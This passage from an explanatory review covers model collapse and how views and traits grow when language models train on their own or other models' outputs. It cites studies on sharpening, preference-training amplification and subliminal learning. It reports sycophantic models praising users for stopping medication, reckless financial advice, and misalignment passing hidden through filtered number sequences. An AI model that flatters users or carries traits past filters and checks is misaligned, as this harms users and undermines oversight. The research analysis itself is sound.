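They also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If each round of replacement adds one unit of error, ten rounds add ten units. With accumulation, the newest data make up only 1/*i* of the pool at round *i* and add 1/*i*² units, so the total is

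1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten rounds, it is 1.55.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the experiment's original stories, so the results don't show what happens to the variety in human writing. Details can also disappear while the average error stays low. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still varied features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

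The proof also assumes random errors, which partly cancel out, whereas sharpening shifts the output in the same direction each time. In the two-wording example, the 60% preference rises to 66% in the pool after ten rounds of accumulation, and to 98% under replacement. With accumulation, the preference keeps rising after that, but more and more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

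Keeping a fixed share of original text in every round can stop the rise. The preference levels off at about 63% if half of each training set is original, but climbs to about 92% if only a tenth is. For a choice that starts almost even, the preference stays moderate only while the generated share of the data is below the temperature, here 0.8, or 80%.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In three, collapse means that error on real data rises, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Four concern the generated content, which may lose variety, lose rare material, blur distinct kinds of material together or include things that never occur in real data. In the last, collapse means that additional data improve a model less than expected.

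These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with generated images, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer, who worked on both the accumulation study and the review of definitions, considers total collapse a remote danger. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

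When there are many possible outcomes, the formula overestimates the time to total collapse. In the same idealised process, every item in a dataset of *D* items descends from a single original item after about 2*D* generations on average, however high the entropy was. Total collapse would still be extremely distant, but rare content can disappear much sooner. An item that occurs once in the original data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, whatever the size of the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise expect some rare content to be lost but no catastrophic rise in error, and they don't know how much will be lost or how quickly.

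Averages over many runs can also mislead a developer who will train only one model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single chain ends far from the truth.

### The debate in 2026

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that training each generation of models only on its predecessor's text harms the models, and that enough human text can prevent the worst damage. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes regular use of real human data as the standard remedy. How much human text is enough remains unsettled, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of it are insufficient.

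*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from generalising better. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof that error doesn't grow without limit when data accumulates, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

Some of the fastest collapses may have come from reusing a seed, the number a program starts from when it generates random draws. The same seed produces the same draws. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own text for at least three generations, starting from the base model each time. In some chains, every text in a batch used the same seed, which was also reused in every generation. In others, each text had its own seed.

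In one StableLM model, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique fell from about 0.98 to 0.15 with the shared and repeated seed, but stayed at 0.999 with separate seeds. Seven of the eight models lost variety quickly with the repeated seed, ending between 0.045 and 0.38, but stayed at 0.98 or above with separate seeds.

If a repeated random draw happens to favour a phrase in many texts, training makes that phrase more likely, and the same draw then favours it again. After three generations, one phrase appeared in every text by the StableLM model. With separate seeds, the phrase still appeared in 46% of that model's texts, so training had stored it in the weights.

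Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent, while the other five changed slowly. One of the three, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up writing loops of brackets and punctuation, yet its variety score stayed near 1 because the sequences were all different. A count of unique sequences can therefore be high even when the text is nonsense.

Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published collapse experiment. In that experiment's released data for one round, three quarters of the texts appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han didn't test how much this affected the study's conclusions, or how many other experiments have the same fault. They ran only one chain for most of their own conditions, although the differences were very large.

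### Which sentences disappear

Counts of words and phrases don't show which parts of a language are most vulnerable. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (May 2026) tracked word forms and sentence patterns in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations of fine-tuning. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on 50,000 passages generated by the previous one, so changes could pass down the chain only through the text. The researchers ran each condition five times, using a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95.

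With Llama 2, the share of regular forms in a set of 200 English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. The model wrote "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, but common verbs such as "go" mostly kept their irregular forms until the tenth. German and Turkish word forms also became more regular.

The researchers also tracked 50 sentence patterns, using entropy to measure variety. The rarest quarter of the patterns kept only 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions lost more than half of their entropy after about three generations, and clefts, such as "It was the receptionists who complained", did so after four. Simple sentences, such as "The trial reduced waiting times", kept at least half of theirs through all ten generations.

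Chance alone is unlikely to explain these changes. All five runs ended with 85% to 89% regular verb forms, whereas chance would have preserved different irregular verbs in different runs. Sharpening contributed, since the final share of regular forms was 92% at a temperature of 0.5 and 81% at a temperature of 1. Even 81% is well above the starting level, so either the top-p cut-off or the model's bias toward regular forms must also have contributed.

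The order in which patterns disappear is weaker evidence for the theory than the researchers suggest. They argue that patterns which depend on conversational context disappear before purely grammatical ones, whereas under a generic account of collapse all patterns would decline uniformly. But the contextual patterns were also rare, and the correlation between a pattern's frequency and its survival was 0.73. Chance and sharpening both remove rare patterns first, so rarity could explain the order. A better test would compare grammatical and contextual patterns that start out equally common.

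### Structure that rises and falls

The study's main test used a structure score, which measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The researchers explain this with iterated learning theory, which holds that pressure for a language to be easy to learn first removes irregularities. If the language doesn't also have to work for communication, the same pressure then removes useful distinctions, as in the human chains that ended with only a few words.

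The early rise could also have come from the model making irregular human text more regular. To rule this out, the researchers started other chains from artificial text that was already completely regular. In these chains, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The rise of 0.02 is small compared with the spread between the five main runs, which ended between 0.29 and 0.33, but the later fall is much clearer.

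Another experiment tested whether filtering the text could preserve its structure. One group of chains kept a random 70% of the passages, while another kept the 70% that a larger model, Llama 2 13B, scored highest for answering questions, consistency and faithful summarising. The table also includes a test of whether the models could interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures.

| Llama 2 measure | Start | Ten generations, no filter | Ten generations, random filter | Ten generations, quality filter |
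|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure score | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the benefit of the quality filter didn't come from using less data. The researchers compare the quality filter to the pressure to communicate in human chains. However, the models never had to communicate with a partner, and the filter could have worked simply by removing incoherent passages before the next model trained on them. Even with the quality filter, verb forms still became more regular and the vocabulary shrank by a fifth.

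A chain can also become more structured without decaying afterwards, at least in theory. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks in which each generation stops training before it has learned everything. In a network with one layer, every pattern weakens in each generation. If each generation learns 90% of a pattern's strength, about 35% is left after ten generations. Networks with more layers can keep the patterns that are easiest to learn and drop the irregular ones, so the language becomes simpler without disappearing. These networks don't sample their outputs, so the result doesn't show that a language model would stabilise in the same way.

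### Does a falling Zipf exponent mean narrowing?

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also presents a falling Zipf exponent as a sign of narrowing. In most languages, a few words are very common and a great many are rare. If *r* is a word's rank from most to least common, its frequency is roughly proportional to

*r*^(−α)

where α is the Zipf exponent. At α = 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often.

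In the unfiltered Llama 2 chains, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82. A lower exponent makes the curve flatter, so the model uses its words more evenly, which by itself would increase variety. If the texts followed the formula exactly, the most common word would drop from 12.7% of all words to 3.8%.

The vocabulary count is better evidence. The number of different words fell from 28,412 to 14,209. A text can use half as many different words and still use them more evenly. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of thinning it evenly. A single exponent fitted to all the words is a poor measure of that loss.

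### Learning from other models

Web text includes output from many models, so a new model may learn from other models' text as well as from that of its own earlier versions. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) tested this with pairs and trios of small models. In the pairs, one model started with science questions and the other with school mathematics, and both also trained on books. Each generation then trained on a mixture of its original data and text from both models.

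The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B after 15 generations. The last column measures how similar the two models' outputs were on the science questions, where 1 means the same.

| Generated share of training data | Science model's error on mathematics | Mathematics model's error on mathematics | Similarity on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| None | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
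| Half | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.86 |

When half of the training data was generated, the science model became much better at mathematics, and the mathematics model became hardly any worse. The generated texts were completions of prompts from each model's private data, so they contained material that was new to the other model. When all of the training data was generated, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics.

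Vu and colleagues interpret the rising similarity as homogenisation. Some of it may be shared competence, since two models that both learn to answer science questions will give more similar answers. On the book passages, which both models had from the start, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even with no generated data, and to 0.64 when half the data was generated, so the exchange added little there. A clearer test would use open-ended questions with many good answers.

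*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of simplified models and finds that whether a model collapses depends on where its data originally come from. A model that trains only on another's output can remain stable if that other model learns only from stable data, but a model collapses if it receives data from an unstable one, even through intermediaries.

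According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model trained on data from only a few synthetic sources is more fragile than a model trained on data from many. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that diversity among the models themselves also protects against a gradual narrowing of ideas. This protection could weaken over time if models that learn from each other become more alike.

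### Vocabulary, sentence form and tone

Rare words should disappear first, whether the cause is chance or sharpening. Chance matters most in small datasets and removes different words in different chains, while sharpening removes similar words in every chain and can do so in large datasets too. Regularly adding human text should slow both kinds of loss, since it brings lost words back.

When models train on generated text, their sentences will probably become more regular and less dependent on context. For example, "It was the receptionists who struggled" would tend to become "The receptionists struggled". *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* cites earlier work in which training on synthetic text reduced variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning.

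Tone is harder to predict, and none of these experiments measured it. Chance doesn't push it in a consistent direction. Sharpening won't necessarily make a mostly cheerful chatbot more cheerful, because temperature acts on individual words and a tone can be spread over many of them.

Suppose 60% of the chatbot's summaries are cheerful and 40% are flat, and the first word determines the tone. The cheerful summaries begin with ten different words, each with a probability of 6%, while the flat ones all begin with the same word. That word is the most likely opening, so sampling at a temperature of 0.8 makes it even more likely. The share of cheerful summaries falls to 48% after one round of sampling and training, 20% after three and 3% after five. If the cheerful summaries had shared one opening word and the flat ones had been divided among ten, the cheerful majority would have grown instead.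 An opinion or personality trait that a model expresses in many different ways can become rarer in the same way. A developer can check for this effect before training by comparing the tone of summaries sampled at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.

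## Retraining on own outputs: whether views and traits grow stronger

A model that trains on its predecessor's text can pick up its opinions and mannerisms as well as its wording. Before chatbots became popular, researchers were studying whether retraining strengthens such traits. Their early results depended heavily on the method for choosing a model's outputs.

### Samples and best guesses

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose people have labelled two thirds of the women as nurses, and the pictures don't show which label is correct. A model that always picks the most likely label will mark every woman as a nurse, so the next model trains on data with a smaller share of doctors. If the model instead samples its labels, it marks two thirds of the women as nurses, and the ratio stays the same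 after retraining.

Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a limit on growth. Suppose each round adds *m* human examples and *k* generated ones to the data, and a model's outputs never differ in bias from its training data by more than δ. The outputs can then never differ from the human data by more than

δ (*m* + *k*) / *m*

If 80% of the new examples are generated and δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 points above the human data. At that limit, the new data are 8 points above the human data, because 80% of them carry the 10-point excess. The next model adds 2 points, which brings the excess back to 10. The limit rises as the human share falls, and without new human data, no limit is guaranteed. The proof also assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

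In one experiment, models labelled the people in photographs of various activities. Among activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model gave a female label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the female share rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when they supplied half. In activities that mostly showed men, the labels became more male. The two groups therefore moved further apart, as expected if a trait grows, but most of the shift happened in the first model, before any generated labels entered the data.

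Retraining can make a model more accurate while its bias grows. In a test with pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs, later models were 1.6 to 2.4 points more accurate than the first, but the share of pictures they labelled as dogs also rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete sentences from the web, restarting from the original weights in each round. They generated completions in some runs by sampling with a top-p of 0.9, and in others with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The human text was 23% toxic, so the first model was already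 less toxic than its data, and the beam search runs widened that gap.

### GPT-2's news articles

The political bias experiment mentioned at the start of this account also used GPT-2. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote a synthetic counterpart to each article, the next model was trained on those counterparts, and the process continued for ten generations. A classifier labeled the political leaning of every text.

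Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 wrote few left-leaning articles, with 46.8% right-leaning and 47.9% centrist. After training on the balanced human articles, it wrote right-leaning text 53.7% of the time. This share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at about 35% after the first fine-tuning, so the left-leaning share fell from roughly 11% to almost nothing at the peak. Most of the increase in right-leaning articles therefore replaced left-leaning ones.

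The researchers generated the text deterministically to make the results reproducible. Taori and Hashimoto's analysis does not guarantee that this method is stable, and sampling might have preserved more of the left-leaning articles. It is also unclear whether each round started from the original GPT-2 or from the latest model, although the paper's theoretical argument assumes the latest model.

The writing also deteriorated, which makes the political scores hard to interpret. In one chain that began with an article about Donald Trump and immigration, the fourth generation kept repeating that Trump was "a man of action", and much of the tenth repeated the words "the president". The classifier gave the tenth a 58% probability of being right-leaning, although repeated words hardly express a political view and the researchers had measured the classifier's accuracy on real articles.

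Keeping a random 10% of the human articles in every round prevented most of the damage. By the tenth generation, 41.9% of the articles were right-leaning, a smaller share than at the start. Keeping all earlier data gave a similar figure, 42.7%.

Wang and colleagues argue that bias can nevertheless grow without model collapse, and cite a second experiment in which all the human articles were centrist. With 10% human text in each round, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, while the quality of the writing held up. But this rise brought the output closer to the human articles, shrinking the gap from about 27 percentage points to 12, which is a reduction in bias by Taori and Hashimoto's measure.

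Their theoretical simulation has a different weakness. It fits a curve to data, draws a large sample from the curve, and weights each point by its probability under that curve before fitting the next one. The curve grows narrower and drifts towards the original bias, even though the sample is too large for chance to matter. However, weighting a model's samples by its own probabilities effectively squares those probabilities, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. The simulation shows that sharpening amplifies a bias, but the sharpening comes from the weights the simulation adds, and without them the curve stayed the same.

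The researchers also looked for separate mechanisms inside GPT-2. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with the political share, 1,033 had weights that changed with text quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance. This fits the idea that the two problems have different causes, though correlations can't show that any of the neurons produced the bias.

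### Seven planted traits

In May 2026, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues published a much larger set of experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained more than 1,000 models to test whether a trait grows when each generation learns from the last. Their main finding was that ordinary fine-tuning is mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it mostly has no further effect.

The researchers used training examples to instill seven traits: bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice. The training examples were extreme. In one, a user has decided to replace all their books with rocks, and the sycophantic reply calls this a "genius move".

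Each chain began with a seed model, fine-tuned on a small set of these examples. The seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model was then trained on its answers. Because every round started from a fresh copy, the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. If *s*ⱼ is the score after round *j* and *s*₀ is the seed model's score, Roe and colleagues counted a chain as amplified when

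max (*s*ⱼ − *s*₀) ≥ 15, for *j* ≥ 4

This test compares each model with the start of the loop, so it excludes the jump from planting the trait. One high score in a late round is enough to qualify, which makes the test fairly lenient about what counts as amplification. But a seed model that already scores above 85 can't qualify, because the scale ends at 100.

Most traits stayed level or faded. Some grew in some chains, but tiny changes to the setup could reverse the growth. For example, optimism about luck grew with 24 seed examples and either 30 or 40 generated answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. When the models generated 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in some chains it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

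A second set of experiments imitated pretraining. The models continued neutral opening lines into free-form documents instead of answering questions, and the next generation trained on those documents. Across three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 12 of 270 chains met the criterion for amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each generation trained on 30 documents, and the growth disappeared when each trained on 50.

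### How much growth comes from chance

Samples this small can produce large changes by chance. In a hypothetical chain, 40% of the first model's texts show a trait, and each successor exactly reproduces the proportion in its training data. With 30 texts per generation, about one chain in five would be at least 15 percentage points higher after four rounds, and about as many would be at least 15 points lower. With 250 texts, fewer than one in a hundred would rise that far. Real fine-tuning doesn't copy proportions exactly, but this calculation explains why growth might appear in small samples and vanish in larger ones without any consistent bias.

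It also makes 12 cases in 270 look low. With such small samples, the planted trait should have risen in more chains by chance alone, so planted traits probably tended to weaken.

Roe and colleagues reran chains that had shown growth to see whether it was repeatable. In one set of reruns, they kept the same seed model and changed only the later random draws. In another, they also retrained the seed model.

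| Trait | Grew again with the same seed model | Grew again with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the latest model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The results for luck are what chance would predict when researchers pick a run that stood out by chance and repeat it. But hopelessness grew in two thirds of the reruns, far more often than random drift would allow, so some seed models must reliably start a chain that strengthens this trait.

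The growth is less fragile than the second column suggests. For hopelessness, the seed model scored about 5 with 14 seed examples, about 40 with 16, and over 80 with 18. A retrained seed model could therefore easily fail to pick up the trait, leaving nothing to amplify.

### Training on preferences

The most reliable growth came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. In each pair of replies, the chosen one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. This setup imitates users who consistently prefer the latest model's replies.

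For each pair, the training procedure reduces the penalty

−log σ(β [log(*p*(*c*) / *p*₀(*c*)) − log(*p*(*r*) / *p*₀(*r*))])

where *c* is the chosen reply and *r* the rejected one, *p* is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave at the start of the round. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it began. At the start of a round, *p* equals *p*₀, so the expression in square brackets is zero. The penalty is then log 2, or 0.69, however strong the trait already is, and training pushes the model further from the original in every round.

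Roe and colleagues tested four traits this way in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with each round of training continuing from the latest version. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little, while optimism about luck grew or stayed level in most settings. Traits also grew when the rejected replies came from the model two rounds back, so the comparison doesn't have to be with a much earlier version.

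The growth almost disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores still rose but stopped rising after the second round. The researchers suggest limiting the number of preference-training rounds that build on one another.

Continuing from the latest model isn't enough by itself to strengthen views or traits, though. The same group trained Qwen3-4B continually on the model's own documents, without preferences, and found no clear growth.

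| Training data | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Rare growth, mainly in small samples | Similar pattern, reported for hopelessness |
| Documents | 12 of 270 chains grew | No clear growth in Qwen3-4B |
| Preferences | Almost no growth | Growth across many settings |

Views and traits grew reliably only when the weights carried over between rounds and the comparison kept pushing the model away from an earlier one. The compounding effect of repeated selection therefore explains the growth better than continual training in general.

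The case for restarting as a defence is also incomplete. Preference training changed the models gently, and after the first rounds they scored about the same as the original. In the restarted chains, a single round may have been too weak to establish the trait, so these chains provide little evidence about what would happen to a trait that was already strong. Restarting also discards any useful changes from previous rounds, unless the new training data contain them.

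### Growth at the expense of coherence

As many of the traits grew stronger, the text became less coherent. The luckiest models eventually wrote mostly emoji associated with good fortune, which the judge scored close to the maximum. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, repeatedly wrote "I'm sorry" or that it had tried everything. A misaligned model produced strings of short insults. Roe and colleagues call this loss of coherence a natural deterrent, because developers are unlikely to release such models or train on their output.

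Some of these cases may not be amplified traits. A page of clovers gets a high luck score, but it could come from the same kind of repetition that filled one of the text chains with hashtags. As with the political classifier, a high score from the judge shows that the words resemble the trait but doesn't establish that the model holds a stronger view.

A trait can grow while the text stays fluent, as happened with sycophancy. In the amplified chains, models praised users for maxing out their credit cards or stopping their medication, often in the form "You're not just X, you're Y", and never advised against it. The sentences were repetitive but readable, so a quick check for nonsense would have missed the problem.

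Continual preference training also preserved coherence better. The judge's coherence scores generally stayed high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round in the example the researchers examined closely. They also measured how many plausible continuations a model had at each word. In the luck experiments, this number rose along with the trait and fell only in the runs that became incoherent. The models had more ways to express the trait, so a loss of variety can't explain its growth.

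### Does this contradict iterated learning?

Ren and colleagues argued that a loop is guaranteed to amplify a language model's bias, but their theory concerns biases in the learner's prior. When every round restarts from the original model, that model supplies the prior. A trait that researchers plant in the seed model then exists only in the text, so it should fade over the generations. The theory is therefore consistent with the finding that planted traits mostly failed to grow.

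The effect of sample size fits this reading. In the chains that Griffiths and Kalish analysed, more data per generation slowed the return to the prior, and bliss lasted longer when each model learned from hundreds of answers. A tendency that the original model already has should instead persist if the model samples, and may grow if the model favours its most probable outputs. GPT-2 leaned to the right before its loop began and generated text deterministically, and the right-leaning share of its output rose.

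Hopelessness fits the theory less well. The original models scored only about 2 and 4.5 out of 100 for it, yet some chains reached scores above 80, and this happened repeatedly from the same seed model. Perhaps these models rarely start writing repetitive, apologetic text by themselves but easily continue once they have started. That tendency would be part of the prior in a broad sense, but saying so only after seeing the result comes close to making the theory impossible to disprove.

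An experiment could separate the effect of a model's prior from the effect of the text it is trained on. Researchers would take a seed model with a planted trait and use the same first batch of its answers to start two sets of retraining chains. In one set, every round would start from the original model, which lacks the trait, and in the other, from the seed model. If the prior determines the outcome, the trait should fade in the first set and persist or grow in the second. Several hundred answers per round would limit the effect of chance, and comparing a temperature of 1 with a much lower one would show whether growth depends on favouring probable outputs.

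Traits the model already has need a separate test. If the clinic's chatbot is mildly cheerful, some chains could begin with a version trained to be gloomy and others with one trained to be jubilant, with each retraining starting again from the ordinary chatbot. If the prior is fixed and the models act as samplers, both sets of chains should end up mildly cheerful. If they end up more cheerful than the ordinary chatbot, the loop has exaggerated the trait. Roe and colleagues planted all seven of their traits, so their results don't show whether the loop exaggerates existing ones.

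The classic theory doesn't cover continual preference training, because each round of training changes the prior, so the trait has no fixed point to return to.

### How far the results reach

The study's models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the preference experiments, which produced the most worrying result, used only one 4-billion-parameter model. Every conversation was a single turn. The datasets were far smaller than those of commercial developers, who also mix generated text with human text and filter it.

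The extreme seed traits and entirely generated later training data made growth more likely, so its rarity is mildly reassuring. But an extreme trait may also be harder to maintain than a moderate one. A chatbot that is slightly too agreeable produces text much closer to what the original model would write, so its successors may learn the trait more easily. Roe and colleagues didn't test that case.

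With only 12 questions per trait, a few answers can decide whether a chain counts as amplified. If three answers rise from 10 to 90 and the other nine stay the same, the average rises by 20 points. The same judge scored every model, so any bias it has toward certain phrases would affect all the results. For the Nvidia trait, the judge scored general caution instead of the narrower opinion the trait's name suggests, because the researchers considered that opinion unlikely to survive many rounds.

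### Traits in data that never mention them

Deleting text that openly expresses a trait, such as the cheerful summaries, before training the next chatbot does not always stop the trait from being passed on. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted sequence, then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. The share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%.

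This is called subliminal learning, and it also transmitted harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, then collected number sequences from it and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of ordinary teachers. Students trained on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of misalignment, gave such answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

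The effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same model or a closely matched one. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any input, even a list of numbers, the teacher's output differs from the original's by about *Jd*. For a simple squared-error penalty, a student that learns to match the teacher moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and

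*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and normally moves at least slightly towards it. A model with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply. The theorem covers only small steps and doesn't determine how strong the inherited trait will be.

Restarting from the original model in each generation helped to prevent growth in the preference experiments, but it also gives every teacher and student the same starting point. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden trait would build up under these conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then ran three separate chains of ten generations, passing only numbers and punctuation from each generation to the next. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers trained to prefer owls mentioned them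 in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

Like most openly expressed traits, this one faded, but it faded slowly, losing an average of about 10% of its remaining strength in each step after the first generation. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so these chains may have preserved the trait better than typical chains. In some other cases, the filter removed about 98% of the teacher's output because so much of it was text instead of numbers.

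Researchers disagree about how common hidden transfer is outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. The add-on's rank determines how complex a change it can make. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. A small add-on may have to mix unrelated behaviours to match the teacher's numbers.

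This is strong evidence for the open models they tested. The implications for GPT-4.1 are less clear, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem isn't restricted to LoRA, but it would hold even if full training moved the student only imperceptibly towards the trait. Vo and colleagues also cite work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures.

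A developer who checks for one inherited trait may overlook others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how hidden transfer affected 30 traits and found similar clusters of related traits across models and types of data. These experiments, too, used open models with teacher and student from the same starting point, and did not test commercial frontier models.

A test can also miss the trait if it doesn't use the system prompt from training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's default system prompt. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt in the owl experiment, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet their internal activations still pointed in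 the teacher's direction for every question. When the researchers added one such model's internal shift to the untreated model, the untreated model began to mention owls without the prompt. Developers checking whether a trait has survived should therefore test the new model under the system prompt used in training as well as under others.

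## When a judge or user selects the outputs

Selection made planted traits grow more reliably than plain retraining did. The judge can be a user, a program or a second language model. If the judge slightly favours an occasional trait and each round builds on the last, that trait can end up in nearly all outputs.

### How a small preference compounds

Suppose the clinic's chatbot opens 10% of its replies by praising the manager's question, and the judge tends to score those replies a little higher. An idealised preference update looks for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. The result is

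*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of reply *x* in the starting model, *r*(*x*) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The odds of praise are the share of replies with praise divided by the share without. Each update multiplies these odds by exp(*a*), where the advantage *a* is the difference in reward between the two kinds of reply, divided by β. If *a* is 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.65, and the share of replies with praise rises from 10% to 15%. If each round starts from the previous round's updated model, the odds grow by the same factor every time, and the share reaches 58% after five rounds and 94% after ten.

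If every round starts from the original model with the same reward, the share is 15% each time. Roe and colleagues saw much the same contrast with planted traits. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed the options in between, using a close relative of DPO. They start each round from a blend in which the latest model has weight α and the original has weight 1 − α. The total advantage is then at most *a*/(1 − α), so it levels off unless α is 1.

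| Rounds | Original model (α = 0) | Equal blend (α = 0.5) | Latest model (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% | 94% |

A blend weighted heavily toward the latest model offers little protection. At α = 0.9, the share of replies with praise would eventually reach 94%, the same as after ten rounds with no anchor. Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a more varied original model can't fundamentally prevent such concentration. That is true when α is close to 1, but with an equal blend, halving the odds of praise in the original model also halves the final odds.

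Under the same update, the most common reply may also keep changing if people prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A. Chen and colleagues simulated this with human ratings of four replies per prompt, and found circular preferences in 118 of 5,042 cases. However, they randomly chose which quality to compare for each pair of replies, which can create circular preferences that no single person holds.

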